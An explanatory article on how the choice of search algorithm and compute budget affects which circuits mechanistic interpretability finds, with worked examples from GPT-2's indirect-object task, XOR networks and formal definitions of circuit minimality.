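# How the search procedure and its compute budget shape which circuits mechanistic interpretability finds

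## What is a circuit, and why does it have to be searched for?

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain what a trained neural network does in terms of its internal parts. Many of its explanations describe a circuit. A circuit is a small part of the network that reproduces one behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name, even when researchers silence the rest of the network or feed it irrelevant signals. Researchers study the circuit instead of the whole network because they expect a small part to be easier to understand.

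Nothing in a trained network marks out its circuits. Even a modest network contains far more candidate circuits than any computer could test, so researchers rely on search algorithms that test a tiny share of these and return one or a few. The circuits they report therefore depend on which algorithm they chose and how much computation they gave it.

### From a transformer to a graph

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between token positions, and usually a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position separately. After the last layer, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next.

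The components pass on their results by addition, so the model can be drawn as a graph. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector at each position the residual stream. Every component reads from the stream and adds its output to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier components. A head in the tenth layer receives the output of a head in the second layer as a separate term in this sum.

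The nodes of a model's computation graph are its attention heads, its MLPs, the input and the output, and the edges are the routes along which information flows between them. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) draw one edge from a to f and another from b to f wherever a component computes f(a + b). A circuit is a subgraph that someone proposes as the part of the model responsible for a behaviour.

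GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that much of this research relies on, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP. Every head takes three inputs: a query and a key, which together determine the positions it reads from, and a value, which determines what it copies. A head in the first layer can receive only the original token vectors, while a head in the last layer can also receive the outputs of 143 earlier components through each of its three inputs. Across the model, these connections, called edges, number 31,320 into heads, 1,014 into MLPs and 157 into the output. The total is 32,491, which matches the figure in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024).

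The number of edges depends on how finely the graph divides the model. The same model has 11,611 edges if each head has a single input, and many more if individual neurons or separate token positions are nodes. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) describe choosing the level of detail as the second of three steps that circuit researchers follow. Researchers first pick a behaviour, prompts that elicit it and a metric that measures it, then fix the graph, and only then start removing parts.

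### The indirect-object task

The standard example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small completes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. The paper measured this behaviour with the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the repeated name. Over 100,000 such sentences, the logit difference averaged 3.56, and the model gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

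One can solve the task by listing the names, striking out any name that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output and identified 26 of the model's 144 heads that appear to do something similar. Some heads detect the repeated name, others reduce later heads' attention to it, and a last group, the Name Mover Heads, copies the remaining name to the output. This account covers only attention, and the researchers left all the MLPs running. When they instead knocked out every MLP after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task.

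### How to test a subgraph

To test whether a subgraph is enough to perform the task, a researcher has to replace the signals that come from outside it. This is called ablation, and there are three common kinds.

Zero ablation replaces each outside signal with zeros. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy and suggested that this was because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may depend on the average signal as a kind of constant. They used mean ablation, which substitutes an average over a set of reference prompts. Their reference sentences had the same grammar but three unrelated names, so the average kept the grammar and lost the information about which name occurred twice. Interchange ablation substitutes the signal that the same component produced on one other prompt, for example the sentence about Mary and John with the second "John" changed to "Sally". *How to use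 and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists activation patching, resample ablation and causal tracing among its other names.

For interchange ablation Hanna and colleagues write the operation out edge by edge. Let m(e) be 1 if edge e belongs to the circuit and 0 if it does not. Let z(u) be the output of component u in the current run, and z′(u) its output on the substitute prompt. Each component v then receives the sum, over all edges e from some u to v, of

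m(e) · z(u) + (1 − m(e)) · z′(u).

If the circuit includes every edge, this is the same as running the model on the ordinary prompt, and if it includes none, it is the same as running the model on the substitute prompt.

The components inside the circuit compute their outputs from these partly replaced inputs, so they work under conditions that never arise in the intact model. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* that this can mislead. They compared pairs of equally large circuits found by four search algorithms on four language-model tasks. In 13.2% to 24.4% of the pairs, the circuit that scored closer to the full model on a standard measure matched the model's answers less often on unseen prompts. Some disagreement is expected, because a small shift in probabilities can flip a nearly tied answer. But when the researchers restored selected signals from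 the intact model, 96 of the 100 persistent reversals of this kind that they had chosen for the test disappeared, which suggests that the replaced signals are one cause.

A search needs a verdict, and for that it needs a cut-off. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, write the test as a predicate, a function that returns only true or false:

Φ(C, G) is true if d(C, G) ≤ τ, and false otherwise.

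Here G is the full computation graph, C is the candidate circuit, d is a metric of how much the circuit's output differs from the full model's on the chosen prompts, and τ is the tolerance. A circuit is faithful if it satisfies the predicate. The metric may be the change in logit difference, the share of prompts on which the circuit and the model give different answers, or the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares their full predicted probability distributions.

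Whether a circuit counts as faithful depends on the tolerance. The 26-head circuit of Wang and colleagues misses the full model's logit difference by 0.46, or 13%, so it is faithful at a tolerance of 15% but not at 10%. Faithfulness also depends on the kind of ablation. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two of them ablated in the same way. They point out that mean and interchange ablation delete only what varies between prompts, so a circuit under these tests has to supply the right name, but the ablated parts of the model still supply the grammar. Under zero ablation the circuit must supply both. A circuit is therefore faithful only relative to a particular set of prompts, ablation, metric and tolerance. The full model always matches itself, so at least one faithful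 subgraph always exists, and the aim is to find small ones.

### The size of the search

A subgraph keeps or drops each edge, so a graph with n edges has 2 to the power n subgraphs. For GPT-2 small that is 2 to the power 32,491, a number with 9,781 digits. Many of these subgraphs are useless, such as those with no path from input to output. Restricting the search to small circuits still leaves too many to check. Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits with 1% to 2% of the edges, and there are more than 10⁷⁸⁸ ways to choose 325 edges, or 1%.

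Each test requires at least one run of the model per batch of prompts. A machine running a billion tests a second would complete about 3 × 10¹⁸ in a century. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) give this limit as the reason researchers working on complex models judge components one at a time instead of enumerating circuits.

Testing edges one at a time is feasible. It takes 32,491 tests for GPT-2 small, or far fewer with methods that estimate all the effects at once from gradients. But the effects are not independent. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the Name Mover Heads together, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. Removing one edge from the intact model therefore doesn't establish whether a circuit needs that edge once thousands of others are gone, which can only be determined by testing the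 subgraph itself.

Researchers therefore use a search procedure, which consists of an algorithm that proposes and selects circuits, its settings, its starting point, the order of its tests and the objective it optimises. For example, Conmy and colleagues' algorithm, ACDC, starts with the whole graph and works back from the output, removing each edge whose removal changes the result by less than a threshold. They treat the order of the tests as one of ACDC's settings, and in one of their experiments it affected the outcome.

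The budget is the computation a search may use: model runs, gradient steps, restarts from new starting points, and prompts. Different studies count it in different units. *MechRL* (2026) compares methods by their number of model runs and by the size of the circuit they return at a fixed level of faithfulness. Hadad and colleagues count evaluations of Φ. On a graph the size of GPT-2 small's, their procedure with the fewest evaluations would need on the order of 15. A more thorough one would need on the order of a billion, but would give a stronger guarantee about the circuit it finds.

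### Three sets of circuits

The faithful set contains every circuit for which Φ is true, whether or not anyone has found it. The recoverable set contains the faithful circuits that a given search procedure can return within a given budget. The sampled family contains the faithful circuits that a researcher actually obtained by running the procedure some number of times. Every sampled circuit is recoverable, since the procedure did return it, and every recoverable circuit is faithful by definition:

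sampled family ⊆ recoverable set ⊆ faithful set.

The gaps between them can be large even in a tiny case. Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical, separate chains of components, either of which is enough to produce the right answer. Suppose that each chain has three edges. There are then 64 subgraphs, and the 15 that contain at least one whole chain are faithful. A search starts from the full graph and tries to remove the edges one by one. It can remove the first edge it tests, because the other chain still works. It must then keep every edge of the intact chain, and it discards the rest of the broken one. Whatever the order of the tests, the search returns one of the two chains, so the recoverable set has two members. A single run takes six tests and yields a sampled family of one, which doesn't reveal the second chain or the 13 faithful subgraphs that this procedure can never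 return.

Changing the search procedure can have a similar effect in a realistic model. *ApproxBrain* (Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues, 2026) searched a simulation of an animal's nervous system, built from its wiring diagram, for the smallest group of neurons that keeps it walking. One procedure reached 148 neurons in five of seven runs, within 66 to 97 tests. Another was still at 221 neurons after 400 tests. Both used the same simulation and the same standard of sufficiency. The researchers therefore call their smallest results "best-found" and do not claim they are the true minimum.

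Early work on language models seldom drew these distinctions. Papers commonly spoke of finding "the" circuit for a task, which Hanna and colleagues say is usually defined as the minimal subgraph that is faithful to the model's behaviour. Méloux and colleagues, and later Chen and colleagues, argue that this wording presupposes a single circuit. The indirect-object study had already given some reason to doubt that there is only one. Besides its 26-head circuit, it tested a smaller one without the heads that take over the copying. The smaller circuit's logit difference differed from the full model's by 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the larger circuit.

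A paper can report only a sampled family, usually a family of one, but the claims that interest its readers tend to be about the faithful set: that a behaviour has a single circuit, that no smaller circuit would do, or that a certain head appears in every circuit. One example is enough to show that a circuit of a certain kind exists. A search that finds nothing is much harder to interpret, as Wang and colleagues found when they checked whether their own circuit was missing anything. They removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, then compared how the two behaved. The 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test. Ten random subsets and the natural groups of heads produced only small differences, so the circuit looked complete. A greedy search, which built up subsets one head at a time to make the difference as large as possible, then found a subset with a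 gap of 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference.

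## How many circuits does a network have when all of them can be counted?

A complete count of a network's circuits settles questions that a search leaves open. Researchers have made such counts for networks small enough to test nearly every subgraph, and for a few attention heads at a time in GPT-2 small and similar models. The results differ widely, largely because the researchers counted different things. One tiny network had 85 flawless circuits for a single logical function, while in GPT-2 small only one set of three heads, among the 14 heads tested together, reliably controls the answer on the indirect-object task.

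### A network that computes XOR

Méloux and colleagues trained small multilayer perceptrons on XOR, the logical function that returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. XOR suits a complete count because it has only four possible inputs, so researchers can check a circuit on all of them rather than a sample. The team ran each subgraph of a trained network without the rest of the network and compared its answers with the correct ones. In one network, 85 subgraphs made no errors.

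They then asked what each of these circuits computes. They define an explanation as a circuit, which locates the computation in the network, together with a reading, which assigns logic gates such as AND or OR to the circuit's neurons. A reading is consistent if the neurons' activations agree with the assigned gates on every input. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent readings each, which makes about 45,500 explanations for one network and one function.

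A single circuit can have many readings. Activations vary continuously but logic gates output only 0 or 1, so someone has to decide which activations count as 0 and which as 1. For example, a hidden neuron might have an activation of 0.1 for the input (0, 0), 0.8 for (0, 1), 0.9 for (1, 0) and 2.0 for (1, 1). With a cut-off at 0.5 the neuron computes OR, at 1.5 it computes AND, and at 0.85 it copies the first input. Counting the low activations as 1 instead gives three more readings (NOR, NAND and NOT of the first input).

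The readings of different neurons also have to fit together. Suppose a circuit has two hidden neurons and one output neuron. If both hidden neurons compute OR, no gate can produce XOR from them, because they send the same signals for (1, 1) as for (0, 1). If one computes OR and the other AND, the output neuron can compute XOR as "OR but not AND". Four neurons with six readings each give 1,296 combinations, so hundreds can remain even after this requirement removes many of them.

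Researchers can also work in the opposite direction, starting with a candidate algorithm and looking for parts of the network that could hold its variables. They then swap in activations from another input. If the match is right, the network's output should change as the algorithm predicts. This test is stricter because it checks what happens inside the network as well as the final answer. Méloux and colleagues applied it too and again found several incompatible explanations of the same network.

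Across repeated runs, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Longer training and added noise still left multiple explanations. The count fell, though not to one, when a single network had to learn several logic gates at once. This may be because a network with more to compute has fewer neurons available for alternative routes.

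Méloux and colleagues also examined a network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. They counted circuits only in the last layers and found 3,209 valid ones. Circuits can also differ in the earlier layers, so the whole network has at least that many.

The enumeration covered only circuits with a sparsity above 0.3, so the counts are lower bounds. Sparsity usually means the share of the network that a circuit leaves out, so a cut-off of this kind excludes the subgraphs closest to the full network. These large circuits explain little, so the cut-off affects the totals more than it affects the finding that there are many circuits. Some restriction is hard to avoid even for networks this small. A perceptron with two inputs, two hidden layers and one output has 10 edges and 1,024 subgraphs if each hidden layer has two neurons. With five neurons in each hidden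 layer, it has 40 edges and about 1.1 trillion subgraphs.

### Every subset of fourteen attention heads

In a language model, researchers can count every circuit only within a small part of the graph. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) did this for the indirect-object task in six models. One was OpenAI's released GPT-2 small. A Stanford project trained the other five with the same architecture and recipe but different random seeds, which determine chance elements of training such as the initial weights.

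He and colleagues replaced the signals inside the candidate set of heads and left those outside it alone, unlike in an ablation test. They took two prompts that differ only in the repeated name, so the first calls for "Mary" and the second for "John". They ran the model on the first prompt but, at the last token, replaced the candidate heads' outputs with their outputs from the second prompt. The swap succeeds if the model prefers "John". A set of heads is sufficient at a threshold of 0.90 if the swap succeeds on more than 90% of prompt pairs.

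This test is more lenient than running a circuit alone because all the other heads and every MLP stay active, and the later ones can respond to the swapped signals. A sufficient set therefore contains heads that carry the information about which name to give, but it may lack much of what the model needs to complete the sentence. This helps explain why the sets are so much smaller than the 26-head circuit of Wang and colleagues.

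The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form about 2 × 10⁴³ sets, too many to test. To narrow them down, He and colleagues first measured how far swapping each head alone moved the model towards the other answer on 1,024 prompt pairs, and kept the 14 heads with the largest effect in each model. They then tested all 16,384 subsets of these 14 on 2,048 new prompt pairs, which took 33.6 million swaps per model. In GPT-2 small, 11 of the 14 heads also belong to the circuit found by Wang and colleagues.

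The table gives the highest success rate that He and colleagues found for sets of up to four heads, and the size of the smallest sufficient set at two thresholds.

| Model | One head | Two heads | Three heads | Four heads | Smallest size at 0.90 | Smallest size at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.072 | 0.466 | 0.905 | 0.982 | 3 | 4 (among the 14 heads) |
| Seed 21 | 0.423 | 0.963 | 0.997 | 0.998 | 2 | 2 |
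| Seed 49 | 0.375 | 0.907 | 0.992 | 0.999 | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 81 | 0.477 | 0.975 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 343 | 0.314 | 0.905 | 0.990 | 0.998 | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 777 | 0.290 | 0.956 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 2 | 2 |

In every model, the smallest set of heads that passes the 0.90 threshold is unique. In GPT-2 small, it consists of three of the four heads that, according to Wang and colleagues, reduce later heads' attention to the repeated name. In each of the five seed models, it is a pair, with one head in the ninth layer and the other in the tenth or eleventh. All six models solve the task with accuracies between 98.9% and 99.8%, so these differences can't be detected from their performance.

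Choosing the 14 heads was itself a small search, and it could have missed better sets. He and colleagues ranked the heads by their individual effects, which poorly predict what heads do together. The best single head in GPT-2 small succeeds on 7.2% of the pairs, the best two on 46.6% and the best three on 90.5%. A head that ranked low by itself might have been part of an even better trio.

He and colleagues checked this by testing each of the 144 heads alone and all 10,296 pairs. In GPT-2 small, no pair scored above 0.466, so three heads is the true minimum at the 0.90 threshold. In each seed model, exactly one pair exceeded 0.90, and it was the pair already found among the 14. The sizes for the seed models are therefore exact at both thresholds.

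However, the check covered only pairs. GPT-2 small has 487,344 sets of three heads, and only 364 of them are drawn entirely from the 14 preselected heads. One of the other sets might exceed 0.95, which would make the smallest size at that threshold three instead of four. Similarly, the trio that passes at 0.90 is known to be unique only among those 364.

The sizes also depend heavily on the threshold. Three of the six models pass 0.90 by less than one percentage point. At a threshold of 0.91, GPT-2 small would need four of the preselected heads, and two of the seed models would need three heads instead of two. The success rates are also only estimates for the task in general, because they were measured on 2,048 prompt pairs. The standard error of a rate near 0.905 is about 0.65 percentage points at that sample size, so another sample could easily put GPT-2 small's best trio below 0.90.

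A model's smallest circuit can even change size during training without any visible change in the model's behaviour. He and colleagues repeated the count for the model with seed 21 at checkpoints between 200,000 and 400,000 training steps, using the 14 heads selected in the final model. The best pair's success rate fell from 0.958 to 0.937 and eventually rose to 0.963. At the 0.95 threshold, the smallest circuit therefore grew from two heads to three and then returned to two. Task accuracy stayed between 98.5% and 99.2% throughout.

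In the same study, He and colleagues also trained 30 recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and carry information forward in a hidden state. The networks received sequences of six binary digits and had to report, after each digit, whether the number of ones so far was odd. Each network had only six hidden units, so there were 64 sets of units to test and preselection was unnecessary.

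To test a set of units, the researchers ran a network on two different three-digit beginnings, copied the values of those units from one run into the other, and let the network read three more digits. The swap succeeded if the answer fitted the beginning that the copied values came from. All 30 networks solved the task with 100% accuracy, but at a threshold of 0.90 the smallest sufficient set had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. An incomplete search cannot explain this variation, because the researchers tested every set of units in every network.

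### What counts as a separate circuit?

A count such as 85 circuits may exaggerate the number of real alternatives. Some of the 85 may contain others, and some may differ only by an edge that does nothing. If a circuit stays faithful with any combination of seven such edges added, it gives 128 faithful subgraphs.

The number of circuits in a network can therefore depend on the rule for counting them. Suppose that the two separate chains in the example from Wang and colleagues had three and four edges instead of three each. The network would then have 128 subgraphs, 23 of them faithful. If every faithful subgraph counts as a circuit, there are 23 circuits. If only those that contain no smaller faithful circuit count, the two chains are the only circuits. If only the smallest counts, the three-edge chain is the only circuit.

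The two studies conflict less than they appear to because they count different things. Méloux and colleagues counted every circuit above a sparsity cut-off that performed the task, including circuits that contain others, while He and colleagues report uniqueness only for the smallest sets. In GPT-2 small, 2,048 of the 16,384 tested subsets contain the sufficient trio. If adding heads never hurt performance, all 2,048 would be sufficient, and counting all sufficient sets would give thousands instead of one. A unique smallest set also does not rule out real alternatives, such as a group of four heads that works without containing the trio, just as the four-edge chain works without the three-edge one.

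The objection has some support from experiments on small networks. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a 2026 workshop paper from the International Conference on Learning Representations, trained small multilayer perceptrons on Boolean tasks and varied the tasks, the architecture and the training. As the tasks became simpler, the networks collapsed to one causal pathway with more and more redundant circuits. A high count in such a network would mostly reflect variants of the same pathway, so reporting any one of them would identify roughly the right part of the network.

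The number of circuits also depends on how finely the graph divides the network. Two circuits can use the same neurons and differ only in the edges between them. With three neurons in one layer and three in the next, there are nine possible edges, so the same six neurons allow up to 512 edge sets. Whether to count these variants separately depends partly on whether any experiment can tell them apart. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, an essay on choosing between rival circuits, reports that counterfactual tests narrowed the choice further than observation or intervention alone, but did not determine which edges belong to the circuit. A count of edge sets would then include differences that these tests cannot detect. He et al. avoid this problem by counting sets of heads, but this leaves open how signals travel from those heads to the output.

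Near-duplicate circuits are a less likely explanation for the number of readings. Even if all 85 XOR circuits were variants of a single core, each would still have more than 500 possible gate assignments on average. Some readings may differ only in name, since swapping the labels 0 and 1 on a neuron's output turns OR into NOR. But the neuron in the earlier example can be read as either OR or AND, and relabelling can't reconcile those readings because they group the inputs differently. OR groups (0, 1) with (1, 1), while AND groups it with (0, 0).

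The raw totals are thus good evidence that the usual criteria fail to single out one explanation, since two incompatible explanations are enough to establish that. But the totals don't reliably measure how many substantially different alternatives a network contains. To measure that, a study would have to discard the circuits that contain smaller ones, then report how many remain and how much they overlap. Even these figures would not show whether circuits with little overlap also work in different ways.

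Méloux and colleagues suggest adding criteria, such as stronger causal tests or several kinds of validation at once, so that fewer explanations pass. They also question whether an explanation always needs to be unique. Any explanation that works may be enough to predict or control a network, but several incompatible explanations that all work are a problem for someone who wants to understand it.

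### Do small networks tell us anything about large ones?

Conclusions from XOR warrant caution because a circuit needs only four correct answers to pass the test. Four yes-or-no answers can form only 16 patterns, so a subgraph with random outputs would match XOR one time in sixteen. A set of heads in GPT-2 small, by comparison, has to succeed on at least 1,844 of 2,048 prompt pairs to pass at the 0.90 threshold. Toy networks may have so many valid circuits partly because the task is so easy. The MNIST result weakens this explanation, since recognising digits is a richer task than XOR and the last layers alone still had thousands of valid circuits, but it doesn't rule the explanation out.

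In small networks, width increases the number of circuits, while harder tasks and additional tasks reduce it. Méloux and colleagues found the effect of width for explanations of XOR, and *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* reports a significant increase in equivalent circuits with larger hidden layers. A language model is far wider than any of these networks, which suggests that it should have vastly more circuits for a given behaviour, but it also uses its components for an enormous range of tasks, which suggests fewer. Results from networks with a few neurons per layer don't establish which effect is stronger in a network with thousands.

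Training for sparsity does not seem to be an easy way to get a single circuit either. The workshop paper also tested L1 regularisation, which penalises large weights and pushes many towards zero, and orthogonalisation, which pushes weight vectors towards being perpendicular so that neurons respond to different features. Both correlated only weakly with uniqueness, although they might be expected to remove spare routes and leave one circuit.

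The tables for the GPT-2 models are the closest thing to direct evidence at a larger scale, and they are more encouraging for finding a single circuit. In each seed model, only one pair out of more than ten thousand passes the 0.90 threshold, whereas the XOR networks have many circuits. The comparison is loose because the GPT-2 tables cover only heads at one token position, and the test leaves the MLPs unchanged and lets the rest of the model contribute to the result. A unique pair or trio of heads is also compatible with many different circuits at the level of edges.

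The tables also show that circuit size varies between networks. The five seed models share an architecture and a training recipe, yet at the 0.95 threshold three of them need two heads and the other two need three. A circuit size found in one model may therefore be wrong for another model trained the same way, even if the search was exhaustive.

Larger tables of the same kind quickly become impractical to compute. Going from 14 heads to 24 would increase the number of swaps per model from 33.6 million to about 34 billion, and would still leave out 120 of GPT-2 small's heads. For models of up to 7.6 billion parameters, He and colleagues went back to searching for candidate sets and used statistical tests to check claims about them.

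## Why can a search not simply return every circuit, or the smallest one?

A large network can have too many circuits to list. For example, a network might perform a task in 50 stages, each with two interchangeable components. A circuit needs one component from each stage, so there are 2⁵⁰, or about 1.1 × 10¹⁵, circuits of 50 components. Listing them all at a million per second would take about 36 years. A search that tries to remove the 100 components one at a time finds one of these circuits after 100 tests.

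Researchers more often ask for the smallest circuit than for every circuit. But a search that stops when it can remove nothing more may return a circuit many times larger than the smallest one. How close it gets depends on which removals it tries and on how the faithfulness test behaves.

### Four kinds of minimal circuit

Hadad and colleagues distinguish four senses in which a faithful circuit can be minimal. They define each in terms of the faithfulness predicate Φ.

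- A circuit is quasi-minimal if it contains at least one component whose removal makes it unfaithful.
- It is locally minimal if removing any single component makes it unfaithful.
- It is subset-minimal if no smaller circuit inside it is faithful, so that removing any group of components breaks it.
- It is cardinally minimal if no faithful circuit anywhere in the network has fewer components.

Each requirement is stricter than the one above it. A quasi-minimal circuit needs only one part that matters, so the rest may be superfluous. A locally minimal circuit has no single part that a search could remove, but it may contain a group of parts that cancel one another out. A subset-minimal circuit has no superfluous parts, but a smaller circuit may exist elsewhere in the network.

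### A network with six nodes

Hadad and colleagues illustrate these differences with a network that has two binary inputs, x1 and x2, and six nodes. The output is the XOR of all six nodes, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1.

| Node | What it computes |
|---|---|
| v1 | x2 |
| v2 and v3 | x1 |
| v4 and v5 | x1 XOR x2 |
| v6 | x2 XOR x2, which is always 0 |

Two equal signals cancel under XOR. In the full network, v2 cancels v3, v4 cancels v5, and v6 contributes nothing, so the output is x2. A circuit keeps some of the nodes and leaves the others out of the XOR. It is faithful if it outputs x2 for all four inputs.

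The network is small enough to find every faithful circuit by hand. If a circuit contains both v4 and v5, or neither, these nodes contribute nothing. The circuit then needs v1 to supply x2, and it must contain both v2 and v3 or neither. This case gives four circuits: {v1}, {v1, v2, v3}, {v1, v4, v5} and {v1, v2, v3, v4, v5}.

If the circuit contains only one of v4 and v5, that one contributes x1 XOR x2. The circuit then needs exactly one of v2 and v3 to cancel x1, and it must leave out v1, which would cancel x2. This gives the pairs {v2, v4}, {v2, v5}, {v3, v4} and {v3, v5}. Adding v6 to any of the eight circuits changes nothing, so 16 of the 64 subsets are faithful.

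| Kind of minimality | Number of circuits | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | 16 | All the faithful circuits |
| Locally minimal | 8 | Those without v6 |
| Subset-minimal | 5 | {v1} and the four pairs |
| Cardinally minimal | 1 | {v1} |

The circuit {v1, v2, v3, v4, v5} is locally minimal by Hadad and colleagues' definition, because removing any one of its five nodes changes the output, although they describe it as only quasi-minimal. A better example of a circuit that is only quasi-minimal is {v1, v6}, which stops working without v1 but still works without v6.

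A search might start with all six nodes and remove one at a time, as long as the remaining circuit is still faithful. The only node it can remove is v6. After that, removing any one of the remaining nodes makes the circuit unfaithful, so the search ends with v1 to v5, whatever order it tests the nodes in. This circuit is a local optimum, meaning that none of the search's permitted moves can improve it, but it has five times as many nodes as the smallest circuit.

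If the search can also remove two nodes at once, it does not get stuck. Nodes v2 and v3 cancel each other out, as do v4 and v5, and no other pair of the remaining nodes does. The search therefore removes both pairs and always ends with {v1}.

A search that can also remove three nodes at once can return any of the five subset-minimal circuits, depending on the order of its tests, whereas each of the more restricted searches can return only one. For example, the nodes v1, v2 and v4 compute x2, x1 and x1 XOR x2, which together cancel out, so the search can remove all three. If it removes them and v6, it ends with {v3, v5}. This circuit is subset-minimal but twice as large as {v1}, so allowing more kinds of removal can produce a larger circuit.

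These results show that a search can make a component look necessary when it isn't. Half of the 16 faithful circuits don't contain v1, and no node appears in all of them. Yet when the search removes one node at a time, the final circuit always contains v1 and breaks without it. Allowing the search to remove pairs makes v1 look even more necessary, because it is then the only node left. Every circuit that these two searches can return needs v1, even though the network doesn't, and a researcher could discover this only by allowing a different kind of removal.

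The compute needed to test every possible removal grows quickly as more components are removed at once. The six-node network has 15 pairs and 20 triples of nodes, but the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small form about 528 million pairs and 5.7 trillion triples.

### What each deletion procedure guarantees

Hadad and colleagues prove what three deletion procedures guarantee and how many evaluations of Φ each one needs on a graph with n components.

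| Procedure | Evaluations of Φ | Guarantee for any Φ |
|---|---|---|
| Binary search | Order log n | Returns a quasi-minimal circuit |
| One pass of single removals | Order n | Encounters a quasi-minimal circuit along the way |
| Repeated passes of single removals | Order n² | Returns a locally minimal circuit |

Binary search puts the components in a fixed order and removes a block from the front. If the remaining circuit is faithful, it tries a larger block, and if not, a smaller one. Each step halves the range of possible block sizes, until the search finds two blocks that differ by one component, where removing the smaller block leaves a faithful circuit and removing the larger one does not. That component is the breaking point that makes the faithful circuit quasi-minimal.

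On the six-node network, binary search takes two or three tests, and the circuit it returns depends on the order of the nodes. The order v6, v5, v4, v3, v2, v1 gives {v1, v2, v3}. The order v1, v2, v4, v3, v5, v6 gives {v3, v5, v6}. The order v1 to v6 gives the whole network. The first two circuits are smaller than the five-node circuit found by removing nodes one at a time, even though binary search uses fewer tests and has a weaker guarantee. A guarantee describes the worst result a procedure can return, so it doesn't determine which procedure does best on a particular network.

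A search that tests each component once, removing them one at a time, may leave unnecessary components behind, because a later removal can make a component redundant after the search has decided to keep it. To catch these, the search can repeat the pass until a full pass removes nothing. In the worst case, each pass removes only one component, so a search over n components takes n + (n − 1) + ... + 1 tests, or about half of n².

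None of these procedures guarantees a subset-minimal circuit, and the circuit they return can be arbitrarily larger than necessary. Hadad and colleagues construct a network whose output is simply x, for inputs between 0 and 1. One hidden unit supplies x. The others come in pairs, with one unit adding x and the other subtracting it. Removing any single unit changes the output, so a search that tries removing one unit at a time keeps them all. With 1,000 such pairs, the search returns 2,001 hidden units, though one would be enough.

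### When single removals are enough

Removing components one at a time works much better if the faithfulness test is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Hadad and colleagues prove that one pass then returns a subset-minimal circuit for any network.

If the faithfulness test is monotonic, the final circuit cannot contain a smaller faithful circuit. Suppose it did, and take a component that is in the final circuit but not in the smaller one. The search kept this component because the components remaining without it were unfaithful when it tried the removal. But those remaining components included the whole smaller circuit, so under a monotonic test they would have been faithful, which is a contradiction.

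The six-node network violates the condition, since {v1} is faithful but {v1, v2} is not. The usual tests on language models can also violate it. In the indirect-object study by Wang and colleagues, the smaller circuit matched the full model more closely than the 26-head circuit did. If the tolerance were set between their two errors, adding the extra heads would turn a faithful circuit into an unfaithful one.

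Hadad and colleagues therefore propose a stricter test that is monotonic under certain conditions. A circuit passes only if its output stays within the tolerance for every input in a continuous region around the chosen inputs. It must do so with every set of replacement signals that the omitted components could produce on some input in a second region, which contains the first. When a component is added to the circuit, the signal it computes takes the place of its replacement signal. If the computed signal is also within the range that the test covers, the worst case cannot get worse.

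The proof also assumes that signal patterns which occur separately in different parts of the network can occur together. Ordinary layered networks rarely satisfy this assumption exactly, because the signals in one layer determine those in the next. A first-layer pattern from one image and a second-layer pattern from another usually cannot both come from a single image.

### Working from what breaks the model

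Even a subset-minimal circuit may not be the smallest. To look for the smallest without testing every subgraph, Hadad and colleagues use blocking sets. A blocking set is a group of components that includes at least one member of every faithful circuit. Under a monotonic test, one evaluation is enough to check whether a group is a blocking set. It is one if the network is no longer faithful after the whole group is removed.

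A group of components is a faithful circuit exactly when it hits every blocking set, meaning that it shares at least one component with each. If a group is not faithful, the components outside it form a blocking set that it does not hit. The smallest faithful circuit is therefore the smallest group that hits every blocking set, known as a minimum hitting set.

In the example with two separate chains of three edges, a1, a2, a3 and b1, b2, b3, either chain suffices for the task. Removing any one edge leaves a working chain, so no single edge is a blocking set. Of the 15 pairs, the nine that take one edge from each chain are blocking sets. A whole chain is the smallest set that contains at least one edge from each of these nine pairs. This chain passes the faithfulness test, so the minimum circuit size is three edges. The search needed 21 removal tests and one test of the result, whereas testing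 every subgraph would take 64 tests.

In a larger network, a search can test only small groups and will miss many blocking sets. The blocking sets it does find still give a lower bound on circuit size, because every faithful circuit must include at least one component from each of them and so cannot be smaller than their minimum hitting set. If that hitting set also passes the faithfulness test, it is a smallest faithful circuit.

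The method depends on monotonicity and can give a false bound without it. Removing any one of v1 to v5 breaks the full six-node network. If we treated each of these nodes as a blocking set, we would conclude that every faithful circuit needs all five, although {v1} is faithful on its own.

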